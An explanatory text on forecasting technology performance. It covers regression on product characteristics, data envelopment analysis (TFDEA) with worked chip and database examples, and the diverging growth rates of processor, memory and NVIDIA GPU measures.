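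Leaving out correlated measures makes the coefficients more stable but changes what they mean, because the coefficients of the remaining measures then include some of the omitted measures' effects. Alexander and Nelson's equation fitted worse with performance measures alone, and they suggested that turbine temperature stood in for many smaller characteristics they had omitted. The 3.7 years for a 10% rise in temperature is therefore useful for predicting the date of a typical engine, but it is a poor guide to what a designer would gain from raising temperature alone.

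Greer tried combining the measures instead. He used factor analysis, which groups correlated variables, to reduce 11 variables for 18 satellites to four factors that kept about 82% of the variation. He then fitted Dodson's ellipsoid to the factors. This removes most of the collinearity, but each factor blends several properties, so a buyer can't ask for one more unit of it. He also advised having at least four products for every factor, a minimum that 18 satellites barely meet.

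Twelve years after the engine study, Alexander, one of the method's inventors, had come to doubt it. In *Measuring Technological Change of Heterogeneous Products*, Alexander and Mitchell (1984) estimated equations for milling machines, airliners and turbine engines and concluded that omitted variables made measures of technological change based on product characteristics unreliable. This is a serious criticism, but it applies most strongly to claims about the rate of progress or the value of a single measure, and less to predicting the date of a product much like those in the sample.

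### Average products and compressed dates

A regression describes average products, so a buyer can expect the first product that meets a specification to appear before the fitted date. In the engine data, the fitted surface lies between the products of the two leading manufacturers and those of the rest.

One fix is corrected ordinary least squares, in which the forecaster fits the regression and then shifts the surface outward until no product lies beyond it. *Technical efficiency estimation with multiple inputs and multiple outputs using regression analysis* extends this method to products with several outputs. But the shift changes only the constant a, so the trade-offs are still those fitted to all the products, good and bad. A single exceptional product (or a typing error in its data) also determines how far the surface moves.

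Regression also pulls predicted dates towards the middle of the sample. If the equation explains a share R² of the variance in dates, a product from D years after the average date has, on average, a fitted date only R²·D years after it. R² is 0.903 in the engine equation, so an engine from 15 years after the average date typically has a fitted date about 13.5 years after it, a year and a half too early. Engines from the start of the sample tend to have fitted dates that are too late. This matters more for forecasting than for describing history, because every future product is later than the average. When Inman and colleagues tested a regression on later fighter jets, its dates were too early for six of the seven, although by more than this effect alone would explain.

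Forecasters can avoid the pull on dates by reversing the equation, so that the date helps to predict performance. They then forecast the performance level at a given date instead of the date when a given level will be reached.

### Benchmark scores since 1995

Wang, Furman and colleagues (2024), in *A Detailed Historical and Statistical Analysis of the Influence of Hardware Artifacts*, used this reversed form for computers. They studied scores from the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), whose benchmark times a computer on a fixed set of programs. SPEC has replaced the programs several times, so Wang and colleagues first converted the scores to a common scale. For speed on integer programs, which do little decimal arithmetic, their average trend is

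ln(score) = 2.69·t^0.25 − 9.14,

where t is the number of months since August 1995. Because the power is below one, growth slows. On this curve, the doubling that ended in October 1996 took 6 months, the one that ended in November 2010 took 45, and the one that ended in October 2020 took 66. The next doubling should take 78 months and end in April 2027. A single exponential would miss this slowdown completely.

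They then used a Gaussian process to model how far each computer lies above or below the trend, based on its number of cores (the processing units on a chip), clock frequency, cache (fast memory on the chip) and threads per core. A Gaussian process is a flexible method that predicts a computer's score from those of computers with similar hardware. It doesn't force the trade-offs onto a plane or an ellipsoid, so it avoids one of the main objections to the older surfaces.

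In a hold-out test, Wang and colleagues trained this second step on machines from September 2016 to January 2018 and predicted the scores of machines from the following two years or so. The typical error was 0.19 in the logarithm of the score, a factor of about 1.2. That is impressive, but the test was easier than a real forecast because the model used the later machines' actual hardware as input, and they had apparently already fitted the average trend to the whole series.

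Collinearity came up here too, so a simpler regression left out clock frequency and used only the number of cores and a setting that lets software spread its work across cores automatically. The coefficient for that setting was 2.2, which implies a ninefold gain in speed. Much of this gain is probably due to newer computers being faster. The regression didn't include the date, and almost all the machines tested on the 2017 version of the benchmark used the setting, so the coefficient partly reflects the difference between new and old computers.

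Wang and colleagues forecast the hardware of future machines before predicting their scores. They extended the trends in core count, frequency and cache separately, listed the possible combinations, and removed those that looked infeasible given past processors. They predict a score of about 29 in January 2028 for a computer near the top of that list, with a 95% range of 25 to 36. The highest score in their data from the 2017 benchmark was 12.4. The range accounts for errors in the trend and in the effect of the hardware, but not for errors in the hardware forecast. If designers put their effort into something other than cores, frequency and cache, the actual score could easily fall outside the range.

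## The case for a frontier drawn from the best products

Data envelopment analysis (DEA) uses linear programming to draw a frontier around the best products, whereas a regression describes average ones. DEA also does not require the forecaster to choose the shape of the surface before looking at the data, as regression does. The trade-offs between performance measures come from the best products and can differ from one part of the frontier to another. Technology forecasting using data envelopment analysis (TFDEA) estimates how fast the frontier has moved and extends that movement into the future.

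### Comparing a product with mixes of others

DEA began as a way to evaluate public services. *Measuring the efficiency of decision making units* (Charnes, Cooper and Rhodes, 1978) discusses schools in Follow Through, an American education programme whose results might include arithmetic scores, pupils' attitudes and physical skills such as treading water. These results are not bought or sold, so there are no market prices for weighing a better attitude against a higher arithmetic score. A forecaster who has to weigh speed against bandwidth has much the same problem.

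The method sorts measures into inputs, where less is better, and outputs, where more is better. For a chip, price and power draw are natural inputs, and speed and bandwidth are natural outputs. Suppose chips A (100 trillion operations and 1 terabyte per second), B (60 trillion and 2) and D (75 trillion and 1.4) from the earlier example have the same price and power draw. A mix of 50.4% chip A and 49.6% chip B would have 80.2 trillion operations and 1.5 terabytes per second, which is 1.07 times chip D's level on both measures. No other mix beats chip D by a larger factor on both measures, so chip D's efficiency score is 1.07. Chips A and B score 1 because no mix beats either of them.

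The same score comes out of a calculation with weights. Suppose a buyer considers 1 terabyte per second of bandwidth to be worth a certain number of operations per second, and adds up the value of each chip:

| Value of 1 terabyte per second (trillions of operations) | Chip A | Chip B | Chip D | Best chip's value divided by chip D's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 120 | 100 | 103 | 1.17 |
| 40 | 140 | 140 | 131 | 1.07 |
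| 80 | 180 | 220 | 187 | 1.18 |

Chip D comes closest to the best chip when a terabyte is worth 40 trillion operations, and its shortfall there is again 1.07. Duality, a standard result about linear programs, guarantees that the two calculations agree. Charnes and colleagues started from the weights, defining efficiency as the ratio of weighted outputs to weighted inputs. They gave each unit "the most favorable weighting that the constraints allow", where the constraints stop any unit's ratio from exceeding 1.

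Each chip is judged by the weights that suit it best, so that it counts as falling short only if it falls short for every buyer. Chip A is 23% worse than chip B for a buyer who values a terabyte at 100 trillion operations, but it is the best choice for a buyer who values a terabyte at 20 trillion, so it belongs on the frontier.

The weights are also less arbitrary than they may seem, because they reflect the slope of the frontier at the point of comparison (Ray, 2014, *Data Envelopment Analysis*). The best weight for chip D is 40 trillion operations per terabyte because a designer going from chip A to chip B gives up that many operations for each additional terabyte.

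### The linear program

A linear program finds the largest or smallest value of a quantity subject to constraints that contain no squares, products or other curved terms. TFDEA normally uses an output-oriented program, which calculates how far a product's outputs could rise without any increase in its inputs. For product k and a frontier at date t, the program is:

| Line | In words |
|---|---|
| maximise φ | Find the largest factor φ by which a mix can beat product k on every output |
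| Σ λj · yrj ≥ φ · yrk, for each output r | The mix has at least φ times product k's level of each output |
| Σ λj · xij ≤ xik, for each input i | The mix uses no more of any input than product k does |
| Σ λj = 1 | The shares add up to one, so the mix is a weighted average of real products |
| λj ≥ 0, for each product j | No product has a negative share |
| λj = 0 if tj > t | Products released after the frontier date have no share |

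Here φ is the efficiency score, λj is the share of product j in the mix, yrj is its level of output r, xij is its use of input i, and tj is its release date. The sums run over all products. A computer solves the program once for each product and frontier date.

Ray lists the assumptions behind such a program: every observed product is possible, any mix of possible products is possible, and so is anything worse than a possible product. The DEA frontier is the edge of the smallest set that satisfies these assumptions. This method doesn't require choosing a shape for the frontier, such as a plane or an ellipsoid, but the assumption about mixes is a strong one for hardware, since an engineer can't build half of one chip and half of another.

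The line that makes the shares add up to one gives the model variable returns to scale. *Some Models for Estimating Technical and Scale Inefficiencies in Data Envelopment Analysis* (Banker, Charnes and Cooper, 1984) introduced this extension. Four invented grocery stores from the textbook chapter *Chapter 5 Data Envelopment Analysis* show its effect. Al's Pantry has 10 employees and weekly sales of 75, Bob's Mill has 20 and 100, Trader Carrie's has 30 and 300, and Dilbertson's has 50 and 400. Without the line, the program can shrink Trader Carrie's by a third, to 20 employees and sales of 200. That is twice the sales of Bob's Mill, so Bob's Mill scores 2, and only Trader Carrie's is on the frontier. With the line, the best comparison for Bob's Mill is an equal mix of Al's Pantry and Trader Carrie's, with sales of 187.5. Its score falls to 1.875, and the other three stores are on the frontier.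 In hardware, the line stops a forecaster from comparing a phone chip with a supercomputer scaled down a millionfold.

Because φ multiplies every output by the same factor, the output with the least room for improvement determines the score. A chip with 100 trillion operations and 0.8 terabytes would score 1, even though chip A is just as fast and has more bandwidth. Charnes and colleagues would not call such a chip efficient. But Inman and colleagues require only a score of 1 in their 2006 version of TFDEA, so a few inferior products can be on the frontier.

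Some data sets have no obvious input. For fighter jets, Inman and colleagues gave every aircraft a single input of 1, representing its ability to fly, and treated all four performance measures as outputs. Lim and Anderson did the same for display panels and turned weight, response time and energy consumption into outputs by taking their reciprocals. Taking reciprocals changes the values calculated for mixes. An equal mix of a 100-watt and a 200-watt panel draws 133 watts if the forecaster averages the reciprocals, but 150 watts if power is an input. Other versions of DEA handle undesirable measures directly, and *Conventional and Fuzzy Data Envelopment Analysis with deaR* (2025) describes a software package that includes them.

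### From scores to a forecast date

Anderson, Hollingsworth and Inman introduced TFDEA at a technology management conference in Portland, Oregon, in 2001, with an application to database systems. Inman's 2004 doctoral dissertation at Portland State University is the full statement of the method. A shorter one appears in Lim, Anderson and Inman (2014), in *Choosing Effective Dates From Multiple Optima in Technology Forecasting*. The procedure has seven steps:

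1. Score each product against the frontier on its own release date, using only products released by then.
2. Keep the products that score 1, which were on the frontier when they came out.
3. Score those products again against a later frontier, usually the latest in the data. A score of 1.5 now means that newer products beat the old one by 50% on every output.
4. Calculate the effective date of each comparison, which is the average release date of the products in the mix, weighted by their shares: Σ λj · tj.
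5. For every product whose score has risen above 1, calculate a rate of change, score^(1 / (effective date − release date)), and average these rates.
6. Score the future product against the latest frontier. It isn't part of that frontier, so this is a super-efficiency score, and below 1 means that the product lies beyond anything yet released.
7. Calculate the forecast date as effective date + ln(1/score) / ln(rate).

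*A Procedure for Ranking Efficient Units in Data Envelopment Analysis* introduced super-efficiency to rank units that would otherwise all score 1. The method compares each unit with a frontier made from all the others. In TFDEA, the score also shows how much progress a planned product requires. A score of 0.5 means that the best mix of existing products reaches only half the planned product's level, so the frontier has to double.

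The original version of TFDEA counted the years of progress from the date of the forecast. Inman's dissertation introduced the effective date because the relevant frontier products may be several years old by that date. In an example from the 2014 paper, a planned product has a super-efficiency score of 0.6 and the rate of change is 1.15, so the frontier takes ln(1/0.6) / ln(1.15), or 3.7 years, to reach it. Counting from the forecast date of 2011 gives 2014.7, while counting from an effective date of 2010.4 gives 2014.1. If another mix with older products gives the same score, the forecast is not unique.

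An effective date can also fall before the release of the product that was surpassed. The Boeing 777-200ER came out in 1997, and by 2007 a mix of other airliners beat it by 1%. That mix included so many old aircraft that its effective date was 1995.8. The formula then gives a rate of 0.992, which would mean that airliners had been getting worse. Lim and colleagues left this aircraft out of their average, although an earlier study had included it.

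Inman, Anderson and Harmon (2005), in *Improving Time to Market Forecasts*, describe an earlier variant that measured how far each new fighter jet lay beyond the previous frontier, rather than how far later jets had overtaken an old one. To forecast, they moved the last frontier forward one year at a time until it reached the planned aircraft, so their dates were in whole years. The later procedure replaces this search with a formula.

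### A worked example with two measures

Four hypothetical chips have the same price and power draw. Two came out in 2020 and two in 2022. In each pair, one chip computes faster and the other has more bandwidth.

| Chip | Release date | Compute | Bandwidth | Score at release | Score in 2022 | Effective date | Rate of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 2020 | 10 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2022 | 1.414 |
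| F | 2020 | 4 | 10 | 1 | 2 | 2022 | 1.414 |
| G | 2022 | 20 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 2022 | none |
| H | 2022 | 8 | 20 | 1 | 1 | 2022 | none |

All four chips are on the frontier at release. By 2022, chip G has twice chip E's level on both measures, so chip E's score is 2. The comparison uses only chip G, so its effective date is 2022. Doubling over two years gives a yearly rate of change of √2. Chip H overtakes chip F in the same way, so the average rate is also √2, or growth of about 41% a year.

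Now suppose a company plans a chip with 28 on both measures. The best comparison is an equal mix of chips G and H, which has (20 + 8)/2 = 14 on each. Half of 28 is 14, so the super-efficiency score is 0.5, and the forecast date is

2022 + ln(1/0.5) / ln(√2) = 2022 + 0.693/0.347 = 2024.

A forecaster who fitted a separate curve to each measure would expect these levels much sooner. The record on each measure doubled from 10 to 20 between 2020 and 2022, so it reaches 28 after another 2 · ln(28/20) / ln 2 = 0.97 years, at about the end of 2022. But different chips would set the two records. TFDEA adds about a year for one chip to reach both levels, because a balanced design reaches only 14 on each measure when specialised designs reach 20.

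If the company instead planned a chip with 30 and 12, the two methods would agree. That chip would have 1.5 times chip G's value on both measures, so TFDEA and the curve for compute would both give early 2023.

They also agree for a chip with 28 and 10, which is even more specialised than chip G. Its score is 20/28, or 0.71, and the forecast date is the end of 2022. Here the most favourable weight for bandwidth is zero, so cutting the chip's bandwidth from 10 to 1 would not change the forecast. When a product's proportions fall outside the range found in existing products, TFDEA can turn into a single-curve forecast. Lim and Anderson (2013), in *Incorporating Value Judgment in Technology Forecasting Using Data Envelopment Analysis*, propose limiting the weights when they become unrealistic.

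For a planned product, favourable weights lead to a later forecast. With equal weights, the chip with 28 on both measures is twice as good as chip G or H, but with compute alone it is only 1.4 times as good as chip G. The program picks the equal weights, so the frontier must advance further to reach the planned chip.

The forecast of 2024 also depends on the assumption about mixes, because the data include no balanced chip. If the forecaster compared the planned chip only with real chips, it would have 3.5 times the bandwidth of chip G, or 3.5 times the compute of chip H, and the forecast would be mid-2025. If the true frontier curved outward along a circle through chips G and H, a balanced chip could have reached 15.2 on each measure in 2022, and the forecast would be late 2023. Data on one real balanced chip from 2022 would greatly help to show which assumption is closest.

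### Eight database systems

Inman and Anderson (2004), in *TFDEA*, list eight computer systems that companies tested on a standard database benchmark between 1997 and 2000. The input is the system's total cost, and the output is the number of transactions it processes per minute. All eight were on the frontier when they came out. Four of them are still on it in 2000:

| System | Year | Cost | Transactions per minute |
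|---|---|---|---|
| Compaq ProLiant 3000-6/600 | 1999 | $160,643 | 8,050 |
| Compaq ProLiant ML570 | 2000 | $201,717 | 20,207 |
| Dell PowerEdge 6450 | 2000 | $334,936 | 31,231 |
| Unisys Enterprise Server | 2000 | $797,935 | 61,390 |

Applying the procedure to the other four gives:

| System | Year | Cost | Transactions per minute | Score in 2000 | Effective date | Rate of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
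| Unisys Aquanta QR/6 | 1997 | $297,392 | 7,407 | 3.80 | 2000 | 1.56 |
| ALR Revolution 6X6 | 1997 | $463,821 | 13,089 | 3.03 | 2000 | 1.45 |
| Compaq ProLiant 3000 6/450 | 1998 | $176,042 | 6,290 | 2.00 | 1999.4 | 1.66 |
| Unisys Aquanta QR/2V | 1998 | $424,297 | 19,118 | 1.94 | 2000 | 1.39 |

The 1998 Compaq shows how a fractional effective date arises. The best mix that costs no more than this system is 62.5% of the 1999 Compaq and 37.5% of the ML570, which together process about 12,600 transactions per minute, twice as many as the old system. The mix's effective date is 0.625 · 1999 + 0.375 · 2000, or about 1999.4. The old system therefore fell behind by a factor of two in about 1.4 years, which gives it the highest rate of the four. Using 2000 as the effective date would have lowered the rate to 1.42.

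The average rate is 1.51. Suppose a manufacturer in 2000 plans a $300,000 system that processes 60,000 transactions per minute. The best existing mix at that price processes about 28,300, so the super-efficiency score is 0.47 and the forecast is 1.8 years after 2000, or late 2001. A $100,000 system would get no forecast, because every mix of these systems costs more than that, so the program has no solution. *Technology Forecasting Using DEA in the Presence of Infeasibility* (2018) modifies the score to handle such cases.

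### Why its developers prefer it

Inman and Anderson argue that earlier forecasting methods don't focus on the best available technology, can't follow changing trade-offs, handle only one output at a time, and need measures that are independent of each other. They present DEA as a solution to all four problems.

Drawing the frontier from only the best products matters most in large data sets. Step 2 removes more than three quarters of the 389 display panels described earlier. But with few products and several measures, almost every product is the best at something. All twelve fighter jets from 1944 to 1959 in the 2014 paper scored 1 at release, so step 2 removed none. Adding another measure makes the problem worse, because it can only lower a product's score or leave it unchanged.

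A frontier is also sensitive to individual products. In Lim and Anderson's display data, Samsung's 570DX panel from 2007 has a super-efficiency score of 0.66 against the 2012 frontier, meaning that five years later the best mix of other panels still reached only 66% of its level. Samsung had designed it for outdoor use, with high brightness and contrast on a 57-inch screen. The panel is the kind of product a frontier should include if its published specifications are right, but an error in one of them would make that part of the frontier wrong for years. The same error would have much less effect on a regression.

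The case for flexible weights is stronger. DEA doesn't require experts to set weights or every product to have the same trade-offs, and it draws a new frontier at each date. If designers used to give up 40 trillion operations for a terabyte and now give up 20, the slope of the frontier changes, and the forecaster doesn't have to notice the change or put it into an equation. DEA also lists the products in the mix behind each score, with their shares, so an engineer can judge whether the comparison makes sense.

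Inman and colleagues say that DEA doesn't share regression's problems with correlated measures. DEA does avoid unstable coefficients, since it doesn't estimate any, but it can't supply information that the data lack. In the earlier example, speed and bandwidth had always doubled together every two years, and regression couldn't date a chip with two more doublings of speed and the same bandwidth. TFDEA gives an answer of four years, because it gives the chip no credit for having less bandwidth relative to its speed. That answer comes from the program's assumptions rather than from the data.

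### One rate for the whole frontier

DEA describes frontiers that already exist. To predict a future one, TFDEA needs a further assumption, which Inman and Anderson express as

future output = present output · rate^years,

for every output, with the same rate. The frontier moves outward in proportion, and past products reveal how fast. In the chip example, the 2022 frontier from (20, 8) to (8, 20) becomes a 2024 frontier from (40, 16) to (16, 40), with a balanced chip at (28, 28) between them.

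TFDEA is therefore still an exponential forecast. It uses a single exponential for the whole frontier instead of several, which is a stronger assumption than separate curves or a regression plane require. It is also flexible about trade-offs only up to the last frontier in the data. The frontier's slope may have changed many times before then, but the forecast enlarges the last frontier without changing its shape.

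It is easy to doubt that different measures of chip performance change in proportion to one another, because compute and bandwidth depend on partly different technologies. Researchers applied the method to microprocessors in 2002, with power consumption among the inputs. Such data can show how similar the growth rates of different measures are.

Even when the assumption is roughly right, the rate is hard to estimate. The 2014 paper gives rates for the six fighter jets that later aircraft had overtaken by 1960. The rates range from 1.026 for the F-89 to 1.124 for the F-94, and average 1.069. For a planned jet with a super-efficiency score of 0.5, the wait would be 10 years at the average rate, 27 years at the F-89's rate and 6 years at the F-94's. The four jets from the 1940s have the four lowest rates, so progress may have been speeding up, but six aircraft are too few to be sure.

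Another concern is that TFDEA's average includes rates only from products that later ones have overtaken. If progress stops in one part of the frontier, the old products there keep their score of 1 and are left out, while faster-moving parts continue to supply rates. Five jets from 1953 to 1956 were still on the frontier in 1960, so they contributed nothing to the average. Counting them as zero progress would lower it from 6.9% a year to 3.8%. That is too harsh, because a four-year-old jet can remain on the frontier while new models are in development, but it shows how much the omission could matter.

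An average rate also hides differences between kinds of product. If chip H had reached only 5.7 and 14.1 in 2022, bandwidth-heavy chips would have improved by a factor of √2 in two years while compute-heavy chips doubled. The annual rates would be 1.19 and 1.41, averaging 1.30. TFDEA would predict that either kind of chip needs 2.6 years to double, although at past rates the compute-heavy chip would take two years and the bandwidth-heavy chip would take four.

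Lim and Anderson, in *Improving Forecast Accuracy*, found that using a single average rate had made some earlier forecasts too cautious and others too aggressive. They gave each segment of the frontier its own rate, which made forecasts more accurate on six published data sets. Local rates relax the assumption of proportional movement, but each is based on fewer products. They also don't help when a new technology departs entirely from the past rate, and Inman and Anderson acknowledge that TFDEA is still vulnerable to such technologies.

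## Do hardware measures improve at a common rate?

TFDEA moves every output forward at the same rate, but the performance measures of computer chips have improved at very different rates. For example, since 2007 the speed of NVIDIA's datacenter graphics chips at 16-bit arithmetic has doubled about every year and a half, while their memory bandwidth has taken more than three years to double. A single rate would be wrong for at least one of those measures. Forecasters can let the rate vary, but then they need data on many more products.

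### Attempts to widen Moore's law

*Further Examination of Moore's Law with Data Envelopment Analysis* (Anderson, Färe and colleagues, 2002), an early attempt by the group that developed TFDEA, used DEA to combine several measures of processors and tracked progress as new processors overtook old ones. Inman later extended Moore's law to six measures. Inman also applied TFDEA to hard disks from 1994 to 1999 to compare the rival types of disk in Clayton Christensen's *The Innovator's Dilemma*, which describes how smaller disks with less capacity displaced larger ones.

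By the 2010s most new processors had several cores, so researchers repeated the exercise with newer data. *Microprocessor Technology Forecasting using TFDEA* draws on a Stanford University dataset that covers 17 manufacturers and four decades. Durairajan, Prado and colleagues added SPEC benchmark scores and manufacturers' specifications in *Forecasting Microprocessor Technology in the Multicore Era Using TFDEA* (2013). Noshad Rahimi, one of those colleagues, gives the figures from a team analysis of 192 processors in a student project, *Is Application dependent forecasting of microprocessors possible?* (2013).

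The output in that analysis was the speed of floating-point arithmetic (calculations with decimals), adjusted for the number of cores. The seven inputs were clock frequency, cores, power draw, silicon area, transistor count, transistors per core and the fineness of the manufacturing process. The rate of change was 24.4% a year, compared with 41% a year for a transistor count that doubles every two years.

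The 24.4% rate is the yearly gain in speed from a given set of inputs, which here include transistors. A chip with more transistors and finer circuitry uses more inputs, so the rate excludes much of the progress that Moore's law describes. It therefore doesn't show that processors improved more slowly than Moore's law.

The 24.4% figure also does not work as a rate for all eight measures. Rahimi assumed constant returns to scale, under which raising the output by 24.4% is equivalent to dividing every input by 1.244. But the transistor counts are base-ten logarithms. A chip with a billion transistors has a logarithm of 9, and dividing that by 1.244 gives 7.23, or about 17 million transistors. The rate would therefore imply that a chip with 17 million transistors could match a billion-transistor processor a year later, which no chip did.

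The rate also moved a great deal with the cut-off date:

| Data up to | Rate of change per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 46.6% | 1.8 years |
| 2009 | 32.2% | 2.5 years |
| 2010 | 23.0% | 3.3 years |
| 2011 | 21.9% | 3.5 years |
| 2012 | 24.5% | 3.2 years |

The published 95% interval for 2012 is only ±2.5 percentage points, but it reflects the scatter among processors at one cut-off date. The shift from 2008 to 2010 is about nine times as large. Progress may have slowed, or the later data may have brought different processors into the average, and we can't tell which from a single averaged rate.

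Another student project met the problem of unequal measures head on. Abdulsater, Durairajan and colleagues (2013), in *Technology forecasting for DRAM*, studied the main working memory of computers and phones. Their inputs were voltage and latency, the delay before data arrive, and their outputs were transfer rate and density, the number of bits a chip holds. TFDEA gave a rate of about 50% a year. They rejected it because density had grown that fast but speed hadn't, and they took density out of the model. The rate fell to 26.5% for computer memory and 33.8% for mobile memory, so speed doubles every 2.9 and 2.4 years respectively. (They put it at three to four years, which is too slow for those rates.)

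Density grew faster than speed, but this doesn't fully explain why the average rate dropped when density was removed. An extra output never raises an efficiency score, so if the other settings were the same, density must have raised the average in another way, either by changing which chips were on the frontier at release or by changing the effective dates. Removing density made the rate more believable for speed, but the model could no longer forecast how much a memory chip will hold.

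### The end of rising clock frequencies

The best-known divergence between hardware measures began around 2004. Clock frequency stopped growing exponentially, while the number of transistors per chip kept rising (Muehlhauser and Rieber, 2014, *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*). Manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several cores on each chip.

Gustavus Adolphus College's *Approximate Microprocessor Technology Trends* shows how hardware measures can improve at different but linked rates. A new generation of chips used to arrive every two or three years with twice as many transistors. Each unit of energy could power 2.8 times as many switching events as before, so twice as many transistors could each switch 1.4 times as often with no increase in power. The additional transistors also let the processor complete about 1.4 times as many instructions per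 cycle. Together, these two gains roughly doubled performance (1.4 × 1.4 ≈ 2).

In later generations the energy gain was only twofold. Doubling the transistor count uses all of that gain, so frequency must stay flat unless the chip draws more power. If the additional transistors are as useful as before, performance rises 1.4-fold per generation instead of twofold. *Power Challenges May End the Multicore Era* also reports that transistor counts kept rising while gains in speed and energy efficiency per transistor slowed dramatically.

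Transistor counts and clock frequency improved at different rates even before 2004, since the former doubled in each generation while the latter rose 1.4-fold. Fitting a separate curve to each measure would have captured that difference but missed the break in 2004. Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* includes an exponential projection of clock frequency to 2016, based on a 2002 industry roadmap, but Muehlhauser and Rieber note that actual growth fell far short of it.

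Memory slowed more gradually. DRAM capacity quadrupled every three years, or grew 59% a year, for about 20 years. From 1998 it doubled every two years, and between 2006 and 2010 it doubled only once, or grew 19% a year. Muehlhauser and Rieber found a similar slowdown in DRAM capacity per dollar. The price of SRAM, the faster memory inside processors, fell steeply in the 1980s and more slowly afterwards. Hard disks got cheaper per gigabyte for about 30 years, until floods in Thailand destroyed several factories in October 2011. Prices rose for a while and then stayed comparatively flat until at least 2014.

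Computations per dollar still followed an exponential in their data. Over the same period, however, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' microprocessor price index fell by 38% a year from 2000 to 2009 but by only 4% a year from 2010 to 2014. The time it would take prices to halve rose from 1.4 years to 16. The index is supposed to exclude price changes caused by changes in the product, which is hard to do for processors, and the sudden slowdown led the Bureau to consider other methods. Before comparing the growth rates of two measures, forecasters need to check that neither rate has changed because of how the measure is calculated.

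### Eight growth rates for one family of chips

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that performs many simple calculations at once, and GPUs now do most of the computing for AI. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) collected the specifications of 102 GPU models released from 2007 to 2025 and fitted a separate exponential curve to each measure. They repeated the fits using only the fastest model of each year.

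Arithmetic speed has several rows in the table because it depends on the number format. A 16-bit number uses less memory than a 64-bit one and is quicker to process, but it is less precise. AI software mostly uses short formats, while scientific simulations often need 64 bits.

| Measure | Growth per year, all models | Doubling time | Growth over ten years | Growth per year, fastest models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
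| 16-bit speed | 62.3% | 1.43 years | 127-fold | 68.7% |
| 32-bit speed | 51.4% | 1.67 years | 64-fold | 57.8% |
| 64-bit speed, models with many 64-bit units | 40.1% | 2.05 years | 29-fold | 41.2% |
| 64-bit speed, models with few 64-bit units | 20.1% | 3.79 years | 6.2-fold | not estimated |
| Memory size | 23.4% | 3.29 years | 8.2-fold | 29.8% |
| Memory bandwidth | 22.6% | 3.41 years | 7.6-fold | 29.6% |
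| Release price | 14.8% | 5.03 years | 4.0-fold | 22.7% |
| Power draw | 4.6% | 15 years | 1.6-fold | 8.6% |

Some of these rates are more reliable than others. NVIDIA rarely publishes a retail price for its top models, so about a third of the chips are missing from the calculations of performance per dollar. The rate for power partly reflects a limit on the cards, because a standard expansion card can draw only about 300 watts, and 60 of the 102 models draw between 200 and 300. The fastest models are no longer held to that limit, and their power draw rose from 171 watts in 2007 to 1,100 in 2025. Speeds and bandwidths are theoretical maximums, which real programs may not reach.

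The 16-bit rate includes a large gain that may not recur. NVIDIA introduced 16-bit hardware in 2016 and Tensor Cores, units that multiply small matrices, in 2017. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the two together made 16-bit arithmetic roughly ten times faster. Growth of 62.3% a year over 18 years is about 6,100-fold. Without the tenfold gain, it would be 610-fold, or 43% a year, which is close to a doubling every two years. This rough calculation suggests that arithmetic speed would have grown nearly twice as fast as bandwidth even without its biggest one-off gain. Whether to extrapolate the 62% or the 43% depends on whether designers will find another change as productive as Tensor Cores.

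The 64-bit arithmetic speed of NVIDIA's best chips peaked in 2022 with the H100, and the B300 of 2025 has very few 64-bit units. NVIDIA could still build a chip with more of them, but it has used the space for units that AI customers want. AMD's top 2025 chip is about 63 times as fast as the B300 at 64-bit arithmetic, while the B300 is 7 times as fast as the AMD chip at 32-bit.

A forecaster who fitted a curve only to NVIDIA's 64-bit speeds would mistake this trade-off for a decline in technology. A frontier that included AMD's chip would show that the capability is still available. The data are strong evidence against a common rate, but separate curves need careful interpretation because some differences in growth come from what is technically possible and others from what customers will pay for.

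### The widening gap between arithmetic and memory

Over ten years at these rates, 16-bit speed grows about 17 times as much as bandwidth. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, use a standard formula called the roofline model to explain what such a gap does to performance:

achievable speed = the smaller of P and B · I

P is the chip's peak speed, B is its bandwidth, and I is the number of operations a job performs for each byte it moves. A job can reach the chip's peak speed only if I is at least P/B.

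Chip A from the earlier example, with 100 trillion operations and 1 terabyte per second, has a P/B of 100. If its successors follow NVIDIA's trends, the chip ten years later will have about 12,700 trillion operations and 7.6 terabytes per second, for a P/B of about 1,670. A job with 100 operations per byte uses all of chip A's available arithmetic. On the new chip, it will run 7.6 times as fast but use 6% of the available arithmetic.

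Language models do both kinds of work. When a model reads a prompt, it processes all the words together and reuses the data it has loaded, so arithmetic limits its speed. It then writes its answer one word or word fragment at a time, fetching its parameters from memory for each one. Patel and Singh conclude that memory bandwidth limits the writing stage on essentially all current chips. They also cite a shortage of high-bandwidth memory that began in 2025 and that the International Energy Agency expects to last until at least the end of 2027.

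The choice of measure can change a forecast date by years. *Can the Cloud Drive?* (Parsa, Han and Choi, 2026) examines whether datacenter chips could make driving decisions for cars over a wireless network. A car that relies on them for immediate control needs an answer within 100 milliseconds. The largest type of driving model takes about 114 milliseconds to produce an answer on 2025 hardware, because memory bandwidth limits its speed. Parsa, Han and Choi expect that time to drop below 100 milliseconds around 2027.

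Suppose the target were 50 milliseconds and the time were inversely proportional to bandwidth. Bandwidth would have to grow 2.3-fold, which takes about 4.1 years at the rate for all NVIDIA models. A forecaster who assumed the time was inversely proportional to 16-bit speed instead would expect to wait only 1.7 years.

### Why other studies found slower progress

The research group Epoch AI studied the same question in 2023 and 2024 and estimated much lower rates. Del Sozzo and colleagues report Epoch's estimates as 36% a year for 16-bit speed (doubling every 2.3 years) and 28% a year for 32-bit speed (doubling every 2.8 years).

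The first reason is that the two studies chose different chips. Epoch AI covered 170 devices, including desktop models and chips from other manufacturers, and each counts equally in the trend however few people use it. Del Sozzo and colleagues included only the product line that does most AI work. The second reason is that the studies treated Tensor Cores differently. Epoch AI put Tensor Core speeds in a separate series, so neither series contains the jump that came when programs moved from ordinary units to Tensor Cores. Del Sozzo and colleagues combined the two and used whichever speed was higher. They argue that the two kinds of unit compete for space on the chip, so a chip can gain speed in one by giving up speed in the other.

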